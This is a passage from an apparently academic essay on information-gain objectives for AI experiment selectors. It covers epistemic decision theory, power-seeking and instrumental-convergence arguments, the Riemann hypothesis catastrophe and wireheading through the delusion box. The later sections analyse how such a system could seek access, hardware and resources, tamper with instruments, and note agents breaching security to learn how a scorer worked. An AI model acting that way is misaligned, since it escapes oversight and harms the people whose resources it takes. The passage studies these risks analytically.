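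Engineers often use the crudest version, which gives one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one. Satsangi, Lim and colleagues (2020), in *Maximizing Information Gain in Partially Observable Environments via Prediction Rewards*, calculate how far this reward can be from negative entropy after the best constant adjustment. For a target with n possible values, the gap is at most ln(e + n − 1) − 1, in natural-logarithm units. This bound is 0.31 for two values, where the maximum entropy is 0.69, and 2.9 for 50 values, where the maximum is 3.9. The bound is therefore weak for targets with many possible values.

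The same paper tests the method on recordings of people walking through a shopping mall. One neural network chooses which of ten cameras to use, and another predicts the person's position on a grid of 50 by 50 cells. The first network earns a point whenever the second is right. Nobody gives the system an explicit belief or has it calculate an entropy, but it still learns to choose cameras that help it locate people. It tracked them better than a system that chose cameras at random and one rewarded for pointing a camera at the person. The test shows that an ordinary reward for correct answers can produce information-seeking behaviour, though it doesn't measure how closely the system's choices match those of a true information maximiser.

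### What the rewritten reward refers to

The logarithmic score takes the system's report and the true state of the world as inputs, while expected information gain takes only probabilities. Since both rank experiments identically, behaviour alone can't settle what the objective takes as input, and the answer depends on which description one uses.

Unlike a reward for a full warehouse, the logarithmic score doesn't favour any particular state of the world. A system that is sure of A when A is true scores as high as one that is sure of B when B is true, so the score rewards only a match between the report and the world. In the 2020 article on active perception, Satsangi and colleagues likewise describe such an agent as having "no preference for one state over another", as long as it knows which state holds.

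Suppose the system receives the logarithmic score plus a bonus of 5 points whenever A is true. The bonus adds a linear term to the value of its beliefs, equal to 5 times the probability it assigns to A. This term is worth 2.5 points at even odds and still averages 2.5 after experiment 1, so the gain from the experiment remains 0.53. Any such bonus also cancels out of Frankel and Kamenica's cost of uncertainty, because the expected bonus is the same whether or not someone learns the state first. A system that only chooses among experiments would therefore behave the same with or without the bonus, even though the bonus is a preference for A being true. If the system could also influence whether A is true, the bonus would affect its behavior.

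The rival view is strongest on incentives, because two objectives that assign every plan the same value give a system the same reasons to act. If a system rewarded for correct guesses would repair a broken instrument to guess better, an information seeker with the same beliefs and options would repair it too. Calculating the objective from beliefs doesn't remove this incentive. But the equivalence doesn't show that an information seeker has a particular kind of world as its goal, as the warehouse robot does, since the equivalent reward doesn't favor one either.

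### Confidence and accuracy

The identity between information gain and the logarithmic score holds only on average, and the system calculates that average with its own probabilities. Confidence, measured by −H(b), depends only on the belief, while accuracy, measured by the logarithmic score, also depends on the truth. A system that assigns probability 0.9 to A and 0.1 to B has a confidence of −0.47 whichever is true, but its accuracy is −0.15 if A is true and −3.32 if B is true. It expects its accuracy to equal its confidence because it treats 0.9 as the correct probability of A.

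Biehl and colleagues use different symbols for the probabilities that govern the physical world and those in an agent's internal model, and here the two can come apart. Suppose the theory that the system favours at 0.9 turns out to be true in a fraction f of cases. Its average accuracy is then

f · log₂ 0.9 + (1 − f) · log₂ 0.1

The system's average accuracy equals −0.47 only if it is right 90% of the time (f = 0.9). If it is right 99% of the time, its average accuracy is −0.18, so its 90% confidence was too cautious. With the failed instrument that gives random readings, the system is overconfident, because it is 90% confident after each reading but right only half the time. Its confidence rises from −1 to −0.47 while its average accuracy falls from −1 to −1.74.

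Frankel and Kamenica's framework lets us interpret this fall of 0.74 bits, because their value of information can also measure the loss from holding one belief when the available data support another. Here the data support even odds but the system's belief is 0.9, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is 0.74 bits.

The gap between confidence and accuracy makes no difference to a system that only plans ahead with a fixed model. It expects 0.53 bits from the failed instrument under either objective, because it uses the same mistaken probabilities to predict both. The two objectives have different effects when the system learns from the rewards it receives. Under the logarithmic score, using the failed instrument would score lower than running no experiment, and training could teach the system to avoid the instrument or trust it less. A reward equal to the system's confidence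 would be −0.47 after every reading, so the failure would never affect it.

Rewarding accuracy requires knowing the correct answer. The shopping mall system learned from recordings that already showed where each person was. In their paper on prediction rewards, Satsangi and colleagues call a target "unknown" if it is available in training, as it was here, and "hidden" if it is never available. The theories in an open scientific question are hidden, since nobody can tell the system which one is true. The 2025 generator avoids the problem by learning from simulations. But if the model of experiment 1 is wrong, the simulated results are wrong in the same way, and the average reward for proposing that experiment is still 0.53 bits.

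## Judging a belief by its accuracy and choosing an act that will make beliefs accurate

An accuracy score measures how well a report matches the world, and a system can improve the match by changing either the report or the world. Accuracy can therefore be a standard for judging a belief against the world as it is, or an end that the system chooses acts to promote. A system can meet the standard without having a goal about the world, but one that acts to promote accuracy has at least something close to such a goal.

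Philosophers who study knowledge and rational belief have argued over the same distinction about human beliefs. In *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory*, Konek and Levinstein (2017) defend the view that accuracy is the fundamental good for beliefs, and that the rules of rational belief hold because they help make beliefs accurate. Critics object that this view implies that people should hold absurd beliefs whenever believing something can influence the world.

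### Direction of fit

In *Intention* (1957), Elizabeth Anscombe imagines a man shopping from a list while a detective follows and writes down what he buys. If the list says butter and the man picks up margarine, the mistake is in what he did, and changing the list would not correct it. If the detective then writes down butter, the mistake is in the record, which should be changed to match what the man bought. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Beliefs are meant to fit the world, and desires are meant to make the world fit them.

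Konek and Levinstein take this as a claim about what makes acts and beliefs good. An act is good to the extent that it causes the world to satisfy the agent's desires, whereas a belief is good to the extent that it is accurate, whatever its effects. If God believes that there is light when there is none, the belief has no epistemic value, even if it is about to cause light. It gains value once there is light, but only because it is then true.

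### The Garden of Epistemic Imps

In *Epistemic Decision Theory* (2013), Hilary Greaves devised a case that separates the two uses of accuracy. Emily is walking through a garden, and a child is playing on the grass in front of her. Ten more children in a summerhouse will each soon decide whether to come out. They can read Emily's mind. If she is certain that there is a child in front of her, each of the ten has a 1/2 chance of coming out. If she is certain that there isn't, they will all come out. In general, if her credence (degree of belief) that there is a child in front of her is y, each of the ten has a 1 − y/2 chance of coming out.

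Emily has to settle on credences for eleven statements, one about the visible child and one about each of the others. Her error on a statement is the squared distance between her credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. The visible child is there, so the first error is (1 − y)². For each of the others, her best credence is the chance itself, which gives an expected error of (y/2)(1 − y/2). The expected total is

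(1 − y)² + 10 · (y/2)(1 − y/2) = 1 + 3y − 1.5y²

If Emily is honest (y = 1), her expected error is 2.5, all from the children in the summerhouse. If she denies the child in front of her (y = 0), her expected error is 1, all from that denial. The expected error rises steadily as y goes from 0 to 1, so no value in between does better than complete denial.

Under a rule of adopting whichever credences will minimise expected total error, Emily must therefore deny what she can see. The rule weighs errors equally whichever statement they come from, so accepting one error of 1 to remove ten errors of 0.25 is an improvement, because the total falls from 2.5 to 1. Changing the score doesn't remove the problem, since Konek and Levinstein observe that a case of this kind exists for every measure of accuracy. Under the logarithmic score, for example, Emily would avoid a credence of 0 in the visible child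 because the penalty would be infinite, but she would still do best with a credence of about 0.06, which cuts her expected penalty from 10 bits to 6.

Most people think Emily should refuse, because the child is in plain view and the behaviour of the other ten children is no evidence that the child isn't there. Greaves concludes that theories which put accuracy first cannot capture the ordinary idea of a rational belief.

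### Assessing the state instead of the act

Konek and Levinstein reply that the argument mixes up two assessments. One can assess the state of having certain credences, or the act of adopting them. Let w stand for a way the world might be, and I(p, w) for the error of credences p in that world. The two expected errors are

state: Σ c(w) · I(p, w)

act: Σ c(w ‖ p) · I(p, w)

Here c(w) is the probability Emily gives to w, and c(w ‖ p) is the probability that w would come about if she adopted p. The first sum compares sets of credences while holding the world fixed, whereas the second also accounts for how adopting each set could change the world.

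| Emily's credences | Expected error if the other children's chances stay at 1/2 | Expected error once the children respond |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for the visible child, 0.5 for each of the others | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0 for the visible child, 1 for each of the others | 6 | 1 |

Someone who wants only accuracy should perform the act of denial, as the last column shows. Konek and Levinstein accept this but hold that only the assessment of states bears on whether a belief is rational, because only states have the mind-to-world direction of fit. On that assessment, an honest Emily has no reason to prefer any other credences to her own.

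An Emily who has taken the bribe does have such a reason. All ten children are now coming out, so credence 1 in all eleven statements would have an error of 0, while her own credences have an error of 1. But if she switched to those credences, each child's chance of coming out would fall back to 1/2, and her expected error would rise to 5. She can therefore see that another set of credences is more accurate than her own and still expect to become less accurate by adopting it.

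However, Emily cannot detect her mistake from her credences alone. After taking the bribe, she is certain that no child is in front of her and that ten are on their way, so her expected error, by her own probabilities, is 0. Konek and Levinstein have to add a principle that she should defer to the chances she knows from her evidence, which give the correct figure of 1. They concede that the principle is not fully general, because someone could construct a case that rewards false beliefs about the chances themselves. Any objective that a system computes from its own probabilities can hide errors in the same way. If the system still trusts a failed instrument, the resulting false belief does not lower its confidence, and the error can be detected only by comparing the belief with something else, such as the sight of the child in Emily's case.

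A further objection is that this reply abandons the original idea, because if accuracy is the fundamental good, it is unclear why Emily should hold credences that she knows will be less accurate than others she could have had. Konek and Levinstein answer with an analogy. You could give your partner a gift that matches their desires by buying socks and slipping them a pill that makes them want socks. This may produce a better match than paying attention to what they want, but it isn't a good way to choose gifts. Similarly, Konek and Levinstein think that rational belief secures accuracy only by fitting beliefs to the world. Their answer is convincing about belief, but it gives up the idea that a rational believer maximises accuracy by every available means.

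The standard can also permit many different beliefs. In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his credence that he will succeed. Any credence he adopts will match the chance, so every credence is acceptable when assessed as a state, even one he chose for some other purpose. The act with the lowest expected error is to become certain, either of success or of failure, but judging Bob's belief by its fit gives him no reason to seek or avoid certainty.

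### Trade-offs between propositions

Berker (2013), in *Epistemic Teleology and the Separateness of Propositions*, draws a more radical conclusion from similar trades. He argues against epistemic teleology, the view that what we ought to believe depends on the value of being in certain cognitive states, such as having true beliefs. Its counterpart in ethics is consequentialism, which bases what we ought to do on the value of the results. Critics often object that some forms of consequentialism would permit a doctor to kill one healthy patient to supply organs to five others. They say such theories ignore the separateness of persons by treating a loss to one person and a gain to another as if both fell within a single life.

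Berker argues that most teleological theories of belief have the same structure. They list things that are good or bad in themselves and settle conflicts between them by adding up the good and the bad. The list usually has two entries, true beliefs as good and false beliefs as bad. William James explained in the 1890s why both are needed: someone who aimed only at gaining true beliefs could believe everything, and someone who aimed only at avoiding false ones could believe nothing. But once a theory weighs truths gained against errors made, it can justify an error about one proposition by truths about others. In Berker's best-known example, an atheist scientist can get a grant from a religious organisation only by coming to believe in God, and the research would then lead to many true beliefs. Hardly anyone thinks that the grant is a reason for the scientist to regard God's existence as more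 likely.

Konek and Levinstein believe that their distinction also handles Berker's cases. They and Berker both refuse the trade, but for different reasons. Konek and Levinstein still hold that accuracy is the value that determines which beliefs are rational, but they deny that a belief's value includes its effects. Berker denies that any value determines which beliefs are rational.

Neither position rules out trade-offs in inquiry. A laboratory with one free day may run a test that bears on ten questions and leave an eleventh unanswered. This is a sensible use of the day, and it requires nobody to believe anything against the evidence, so an objection to trade-offs in belief does not automatically carry over to inquiry. Berker likewise treats a goal-directed account of what we should do as much less problematic than a goal-directed account of what we should believe. The literature often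 discusses belief and inquiry together. *Tradeoffs, Self-Promotion, and Epistemic Teleology* describes the teleological view as assessing methods of inquiry and habits of mind along with beliefs, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* applies arguments from accuracy to gathering evidence as well as to credences.

### Evidence without a goal

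Thomas Kelly argued in 2003 against the idea that rational belief is just a matter of taking effective means to one's cognitive goals. A person can have evidence for a claim, and so good reason to believe it, without having the goal of knowing about it. For example, someone looking forward to a film may not want to know how it ends. If a friend gives away the ending, that person has strong evidence about it and would be irrational to doubt it, even though believing it serves none of their goals and frustrates one of them.

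Someone's reasons to look for evidence depend on what they want to know and what else they care about, but their reasons to believe what they find come from the evidence. Before the friend spoke, the filmgoer had no reason to search for the ending and had a reason to avoid reviews.

Some philosophers reply to Kelly that reasons for belief do come from goals, but that these are the goals of a believer's community rather than the believer's own. Even if they are right, a believer could respond properly to evidence without personally having the goal. This could be true of a predictor whose designers want accurate answers and build it to respond to its data, since the predictor itself need not want anything. An experiment selector, in contrast, ranks ways of getting more data.

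### One system that does both

Konek and Levinstein point out that one could assess almost any act by the accuracy it would produce, including building the Large Hadron Collider or reading your sister's diary. Someone who leaves the diary closed may end up with less accurate beliefs, but that does not make their beliefs irrational. They argue that such assessments are practical "whether you care primarily about accuracy or apple pie". Choosing experiment 1 is the same kind of act as building the collider. Their reply to Greaves can therefore show that a predictor's beliefs are free of goals, but it does not extend to the experiment selector. If anything, it implies that the selector's choices are like those of an agent whose utility happens to be epistemic.

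The formula for expected information gain supports this reading. Its weights, P(y | e), depend on the chosen experiment, so it accounts for what the choice would bring about. But the standard set-up assumes that the choice does not change the target. Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, published in 1954, relies on a similar assumption, and Konek and Levinstein illustrate what happens when it fails. In their example, a cook who treats the chance of a satisfying dinner as independent of whether the oven is on will leave it off every evening, because that saves gas either way. An information seeker whose experiments could change the target would likewise need a calculation that includes those changes.

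Nothing in the definitions prevents a system from keeping its beliefs free of goals while choosing acts for their effects. It could update by Bayes' rule without regard to what its beliefs will cause, and then use those beliefs to rank its options. If Emily were built this way, she could not take the bribe, since her credence in the visible child would follow from what she sees. But if she could lock the summerhouse door before the children decide whether to come out, doing so would reduce her total error from 2.5 to 0, which is lower than the bribe would achieve. She would know that none of the ten could come out, and her evidence would support every one of her beliefs. Checking only whether her credences were accurate would not reveal the interference, because it lies entirely in the act.

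The separation is harder to maintain if one network learns both tasks from one score. Suppose its credence in the visible child is 0.9 during training, and its other credences match the chances. If the training data hold the other children's behaviour fixed, only the term (1 − y)² depends on y. Its slope at 0.9 is −0.2, so a higher credence reduces the error and training pushes the network towards the truth. If the children respond to the network's credence and the score counts the result, the slope is instead 3 − 3y, or +0.3, so a lower credence reduces the error and training pushes the network towards denial. The score is squared error in both cases, but the direction of the push depends on whether the outcomes respond to the credence. Bengio and colleagues require a predictor's training to satisfy consequence invariance, a condition meant to exclude the second kind of push.

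The experiment generator that Bengio and colleagues proposed in 2025 falls between these two kinds of training. The experiment it proposes affects the simulated results but not the theories used to simulate them, so the generator would get no reward for changing which theory is true.

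## Why a system that wants only to learn may want instruments, access and resources

An experiment selector gets its evidence through instruments, computers and people, and its actions can affect all of these, even though it usually cannot change which theory is true. A system that values only what it learns can therefore have reasons to repair a machine, obtain a password or raise money.

In AI safety, a convergent instrumental goal is something that helps with a very wide range of aims. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual candidates, which include staying in operation, gaining resources and information, and keeping options open. Information is normally listed as a means to something else, such as making paperclips, but for an experiment selector it is the end, and the other items may become means to it.

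### The chain from action to objective

A causal influence diagram represents a decision problem with shapes and arrows. A square stands for the system's decision, a diamond for its objective, and circles for everything else. Arrows into a circle or diamond show what can affect it, while arrows into a square show what the system knows when it decides.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) uses these diagrams to identify which things a system could benefit from influencing. In one example, a program chooses posts to show a user, and its objective is the number of clicks. The posts affect clicks both directly and through their effect on the user's opinions. The program might therefore get more clicks by showing posts that stir up strong emotions, if an emotional user's clicks are easier to predict. The paper suggests changing the objective to the number of clicks predicted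 by a separate model of the user's original preferences. The posts would still affect the user's opinions, but this would no longer affect the objective.

A system has an instrumental control incentive on a variable X if its influence on X matters to its objective. To check this, start with an optimal decision. Then imagine that X alone takes the value it would have had under some other decision d, while everything else stays as the optimal decision left it. The incentive exists if the expected value of the objective changes:

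E[U with X replaced by X_d] ≠ E[U]

Here U is the objective, X_d is the value X would have had under d, and the inequality must hold for every optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows such an incentive exactly when a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to the objective.

For an experiment selector, the main path is

plan → instrument → reading → posterior → information score

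Another arrow runs from the true theory to the reading. The test picks out the instrument, the reading and the posterior, but not the true theory, because no arrow leads there from the plan. Everitt and colleagues have a separate concept, value of control, for variables that a system would benefit from setting if it could. The true theory can have value of control, since a system that could choose a law of nature would know which one it had chosen. But the system has no control incentive on something it can't affect. If the target were tomorrow's room temperature and the system ran the heating, an arrow would lead from the plan to the target, and the test would pick out the target too.

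The path can also include more steps before the instrument. An instrument may need electricity, spare parts and a technician's permission, and the test picks out any of these that the plan can affect. Goods in a warehouse matter to the score only if the system can sell them to pay for the instrument. Money and people can therefore become relevant to an objective that has no term for either.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) separates two reasons a system can have for influencing something on the path, direct control and information. In its fitness tracker example, the incentive to influence physical activity is for direct control, and the incentive to influence the tracker's firmware is for information. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues give a rule that helps tell the two apart.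 If every path from a variable to the objective passes through one of the system's own actions, the only reason to influence the variable is to make it more informative about something else.

Under this rule, a system that reports its probabilities and receives the logarithmic score has only one reason to influence the instrument, which is to get better evidence. This is because the report is one of the system's actions, and every path from the instrument to the score passes through it. If the score comes directly from the posterior, the path passes through a calculation instead of an action, and the rule no longer excludes other reasons. The system may then have reason to fake observations if the calculation doesn't account for what the system has done.

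As the reward-tampering paper points out, the diagrams can rule out an instrumental goal but can't establish that one exists, because an arrow means only that one thing may affect another. The diagrams also require the analyst to know the causal links, and they don't show how strong an incentive is, which takes numbers to measure.

### A choice between reading now and getting access

Suppose a selector gives equal probability to theories A and B and has two steps to learn. It has a weak instrument that runs experiment 2, which is positive with probability 0.6 under A and 0.4 under B. It can use one step to get access to a strong instrument that runs experiment 1, which is positive with probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B.

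Two readings from the weak instrument agree with probability 0.52. When they agree, the theory they favour has a probability of 0.69, which leaves 0.89 bits of entropy. Otherwise the readings cancel out and leave the full 1 bit. The average remaining entropy is 0.943 bits, so the expected gain from two readings is 0.057 bits.

| Plan | Gain in step 1 | Gain in step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reading, then weak reading | 0.029 bits | 0.028 bits | 0.057 bits |
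| Access, then strong reading | 0 | 0.531 bits | 0.531 bits |
| Weak reading, then access | 0.029 bits | 0 | 0.029 bits |

A selector that looks one step ahead takes the weak reading, which provides 0.029 bits, because getting access provides no information by itself. It makes the same choice in the second step and would keep making it in a longer series. A selector that looks two steps ahead seeks access, because two weak readings provide 0.057 bits, while getting access and then using it provides 0.531.

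The control-incentive test gives the same result. The theorem covers a single decision, but Everitt and colleagues note that this decision can be the choice of a whole policy. The best plan here is to get access and then take one reading. If only the instrument were as it would have been without access, the reading would be worth 0.029 bits instead of 0.531, so the selector has a control incentive on the instrument. A selector that scores only the current step has no path from access to its score, which is why some designers see one-step selection as a safeguard.

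The incentive remains even if the example changes quite a lot. If the attempt to get access might fail, and failure would leave time for one weak reading, the attempt is still worth making when its chance of success is above about 1 in 18. The selector would also take seventeen steps to get access for one strong reading, because eighteen weak readings would yield less information. If the objective included a penalty for access, the penalty would have to exceed 0.47 bits for the selector to stay with the weak instrument.

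The set of available actions matters as much as how far ahead the system plans. As with the repair of the broken instrument, a selector that looks only one step ahead will seek access if it can choose "get access and then take a reading" as a single experiment. Limiting the number of steps therefore restrains a system only if each step is small.

Access to the strong instrument would be useful to almost anyone interested in the question. If someone reversed each strong reading with probability 0.375, the results would have the same probabilities as the weak instrument's. A person with the strong instrument can therefore do at least as well as someone with the weak one, whatever they want the answer for.

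People who need the answer for a decision often have a reason to stop taking readings. Someone who earns a point for naming the right theory gains nothing from a second strong reading, but a system that seeks only information still gains from it. Even after five strong readings, 0.04 bits of uncertainty remain on average, and no finite number of readings removes all of it. Unless the objective also penalizes gathering information, the system always has some reason to take another reading or find a better instrument.

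### The machine that settles the Riemann hypothesis

A well-known thought experiment takes this reasoning to an extreme. *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, describes an AI that is asked to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. The AI turns all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, exterminating humanity in the process. The entry says the idea possibly comes from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discussed a version in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, according to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*.

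The machine gains at most 1 bit by learning whether the hypothesis is true, and it need not prefer either answer. Computers play the role of the strong instrument here. This comparison requires treating computation as a source of evidence, whereas standard Bayesian theory assumes that a reasoner already knows every mathematical truth. The danger arises if more hardware always makes the machine a little more likely to reach the right answer and nothing else in its objective counts against taking the hardware.

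In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check each step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he guided the work towards the right setting before "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz also quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent commentator on AI risk, who says that proving the hypothesis was the challenge most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerous AI.

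The proof shows that the question could be settled without a solar system's worth of hardware. It doesn't test the thought experiment's main claim, which is about a machine that pursues one objective regardless of what else is lost. Claude worked with a mathematician who was satisfied once they had a proof. Williams observes that the proof could be wrong only if every checking program had an unnoticed bug. A machine that put the chance of this at one in a million would still have about 0.00002 bits of uncertainty. That is negligible to a person, but a machine whose only objective was certainty would still have a reason to build another checker.

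### Whether a curious AI would preserve humanity

When Elon Musk launched the company xAI in 2023, he argued that curiosity could make AI safe. He thought a maximally curious AI that was trying to understand the universe would favour humanity because humanity is much more interesting than its absence, just as "Earth is vastly more interesting than Mars" (quoted in Scott Alexander's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan*, 2023). He also saw this as an alternative to programming morality into an AI, since doing that raises the question of whose morality to use.

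Alexander replies that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that the flies usually come to harm. A curious AI might find suffering as interesting as happiness, or let half of humanity flourish and keep the other half as a control group. It might instead scan people and study simulations of them, which would need fewer resources. Once it had learned what it could, it might take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

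The two instruments show where Musk's argument falls short. Suppose a laboratory has room for only one of them. The weak instrument is interesting because it offers more information than an empty room, but an information seeker would still remove it to make space for the strong one. Its value also falls as the system learns. After one strong reading, a weak reading is worth only 0.01 bits, compared with 0.21 for another strong one. People would be safe only if they were always the best available use of the space and materials they need. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes a similar point about an AI that cares about truth above all else. It argues that happy, healthy and free people are not an efficient use of resources for producing truths.

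Alexander also doubts that anyone could reliably train an AI to be curious in the intended way, because different kinds of curiosity could produce the same behaviour in training. Some of the resulting dangers depend on how curiosity is defined. An AI that valued complexity might replace people with random noise, which is more complex. An AI that valued expected information gain would have no reason to do this, since a coin toss has a value of zero by that measure. An AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system might empty the solar system to make the answer simple. An information objective carries that danger only if the system can change the fact it is trying to learn.

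Most searches for information serve some other purpose. *Maximal curiousity is not useful*, another reply to the idea of a maximally curious AI, says that people usually want truths because they help them make useful predictions, and contrasts this with a child who loves dinosaurs. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that a security breach involving AI agents seemed to be motivated mainly by a wish to understand how a scorer worked. That learning was a means to a passing score, so the case provides little evidence about how a system that valued information for its own sake would behave.

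### Thorstad's case against the general argument

The philosopher David Thorstad thinks that arguments of this kind move too quickly from what would be useful to what an AI would do. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims:

- Goal Realization: some things would make a wide range of goals easier to achieve.
- Goal Pursuit: a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
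- Catastrophic Goal Pursuit: they would pursue them to a degree that, if successful, would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Money would help Thorstad achieve many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even with a guarantee of getting away with it, because other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law matter too. Moving from the first claim to the second therefore needs an argument, and moving to the third needs a stronger one. The two-step example shows that access is useful and that a pure information maximiser would seek it. It does not show how much harm such a system would do to get access, because getting access in the example harms no one.

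The main formal result Thorstad criticises is a 2021 theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues. In their model, an agent moves between states that carry rewards. They show that when one move leads to more options than another, it is the best move under most ways of redistributing the rewards among the states. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is best under most of these reward assignments.

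In reply, Thorstad replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same theorem implies that most reward assignments favour going there. Either designers can make agents harmless by offering them Dreamland, or counting states is a poor guide to what sophisticated agents will do. Thorstad adds that an agent acts on the rewards it actually has, so facts about rearranged rewards are little help in predicting its behaviour.

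These objections work well against a prediction about agents with unknown goals, but they have less force against the two-step example, which starts from a known objective and doesn't count reward assignments. An information seeker would have no reason to enter Dreamland, however many states it contained, if no evidence about A and B could reach it there. Tarsney concludes that the claim about power contains "at least an element of truth" but may have limited use for prediction. One reason is that ranking an agent's options by power sometimes requires knowing its final goals, though Tarsney thinks the claim is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. With an information objective, the goal is known, so the options are easier to rank. A powerful instrument ranks high if it can provide evidence about the target. An expensive telescope is worth nothing to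 a system with a question about chemistry, unless the system can sell or trade the telescope.

A different model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, is closer to the case of an information seeker. As Thorstad (2024) explains in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, the model divides the world into regions from which an agent can take resources. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and can extract resources there without a net loss of resources and use them to gain something elsewhere, every optimal plan takes resources from that region or exploits it in some other way. If the agent could lose at most c by changing the region, the same conclusion holds when the gain elsewhere exceeds c. The charge for access in the two-step example works the same way, and the selector stops seeking access when the charge reaches 0.47 bits.

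Thorstad finds this result unsurprising. Thorstad cares little about the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them every morning, but that doesn't show how agents treat things they do care about. Designers could also give a large weight to the region where people live. This reply is fair for most AI systems, but it doesn't apply to a system whose whole objective is expected information gain, because that objective sets c to zero for everything that has no bearing on the evidence. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues want around their experiment generator would screen out harmful experiments, which would limit the system from outside its objective.

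Thorstad also doubts that advanced systems would be so single-minded. In the 2026 paper, Thorstad describes giving the language model GPT-4o the sole aim of curing cancer as quickly as possible, then asking whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research. The model refused and gave moral reasons. This suggests that a system given a narrow instruction need not pursue it single-mindedly, although a model's answer is weak evidence of how it would act.

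The argument also depends on how heavily an agent discounts the future. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents would accumulate resources at others' expense, but only when γ, the weight an agent gives each step relative to the one before, is close to 1. Seeking access to the strong instrument takes much less patience, since a selector would do it even if the second step counted for just 6% as much as the first. Large projects take far more patience. Even with γ at 0.99, complete certainty a thousand steps away is worth only 0.00004 bits now, far less than a single weak reading.

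A longer horizon can weaken the incentive. After 500 weak readings, the remaining uncertainty is below 0.0001 bits on average, so a selector with 500 steps and no discounting would gain almost nothing from the strong instrument. The incentive to acquire better instruments is strongest when the evidence the system can already get won't settle the question in the time available.

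## Whether an information seeker would corrupt its own evidence

A system that can repair an instrument can usually tamper with it too, and fabricating a reading takes less work than making a measurement. Researchers call this shortcut wireheading in reward-seeking systems. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) defines it as manipulating the measurement of reward instead of pursuing what the reward stands for. The term comes from 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively. An information seeker might seem prone to the same problem, since its score also depends on its instruments' readings.

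### The delusion box

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, studied the problem with an imagined device called a delusion box, which sits between the world and the agent's sensors. At each step, the agent sends an action to the world and a program to the box. The world responds, the box runs the program on the response, and the agent observes the output. At first the program passes everything through unchanged, but the agent can replace it with one that blocks the world's signals and outputs anything the agent chooses.

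The four agents are variants of AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideally intelligent agent that no real computer could run. Each agent starts with a prior over all computer programs that might be producing its observations, and drops the programs that its experience contradicts. It picks the action with the highest expected utility over the steps ahead. The agents differ only in their utility functions and how they weight future steps.

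| Agent | What it scores | What the box offers it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward seeker | A reward between 0 and 1 that arrives with each observation | A reward of 1 at every step |
| Goal seeker | One point when its observations match the goal, halved for each step of delay | The shortest series of observations that counts as success |
| Prediction seeker | One point for each observation it predicts correctly | A series it cannot get wrong |
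| Knowledge seeker | The prior probability of all the programs it has ruled out by a set future step | Nothing, once it knows how the box works |

The reward seeker uses the box once it is confident enough that the box exists. Let P be the probability it gives to having a box, and r the average reward it expects if it leaves the box alone. Using the box is worth at least P per step. Not using it is worth at most P · r + (1 − P), even on the generous assumption that a world without a box would always pay the full reward of 1. The first is larger when

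P > 1 / (2 − r)

An agent that can honestly earn 0.5 per step will therefore use the box by the time it is two-thirds sure the box exists.

The goal seeker will try the box at a lower probability, because it values success much less the later it comes. If honest work would reach the goal in ten steps, and three fake observations would look like success, the box is worth trying if it has more than a 1 in 128 chance of working. The prediction seeker makes errors while it learns about an unfamiliar world, and makes more of them in a more complex world. It would make none with a box that prints the same symbol forever, so Ring and Orseau argue that this agent will switch to the box as soon as it thinks that one probably exists. Both agents have to replace their observations, so they can no longer see the world, whereas the reward seeker only has to overwrite its reward and can still see everything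 else.

In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents*, Orseau proposed the knowledge seeker as an agent that needs no teacher and aims only to explore its world as well as possible. The box is of little use to such an agent. For example, an agent might know that it has a box and that it lives in one of 16 equally likely worlds. The worlds differ in the yes-or-no signals they send, and each honest signal rules out half of the remaining worlds, so after four only the true world is left. If the agent instead programs the box to print "yes" four times, it sees the same thing whichever world it is in, so it rules out none of them. A prediction seeker in the same position would expect to predict two of the four honest signals correctly, but all four of the signals it programmed.

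Ring and Orseau argue from prior probability. By using the box, an agent can at best learn that it lives in some world with a box. Those worlds have a higher total probability than the true world alone, so the agent can still rule out more of them, but only by looking at what lies behind the box.

Ring and Orseau present these results as "statements" with "arguments" instead of theorems with proofs. Hibbard (2012), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, notes that the arguments are not complete proofs. The statement about the knowledge seeker covers only an optimal agent, which already knows the true environment when it plans, although its score still depends on what a learner would have ruled out. For an agent that has to learn about its environment, Ring and Orseau say only that they expect similar behaviour. They also claim only that the agent won't use the box consistently. It might well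 try the box once or twice to find out what it does.

### The agent most interested in its environment

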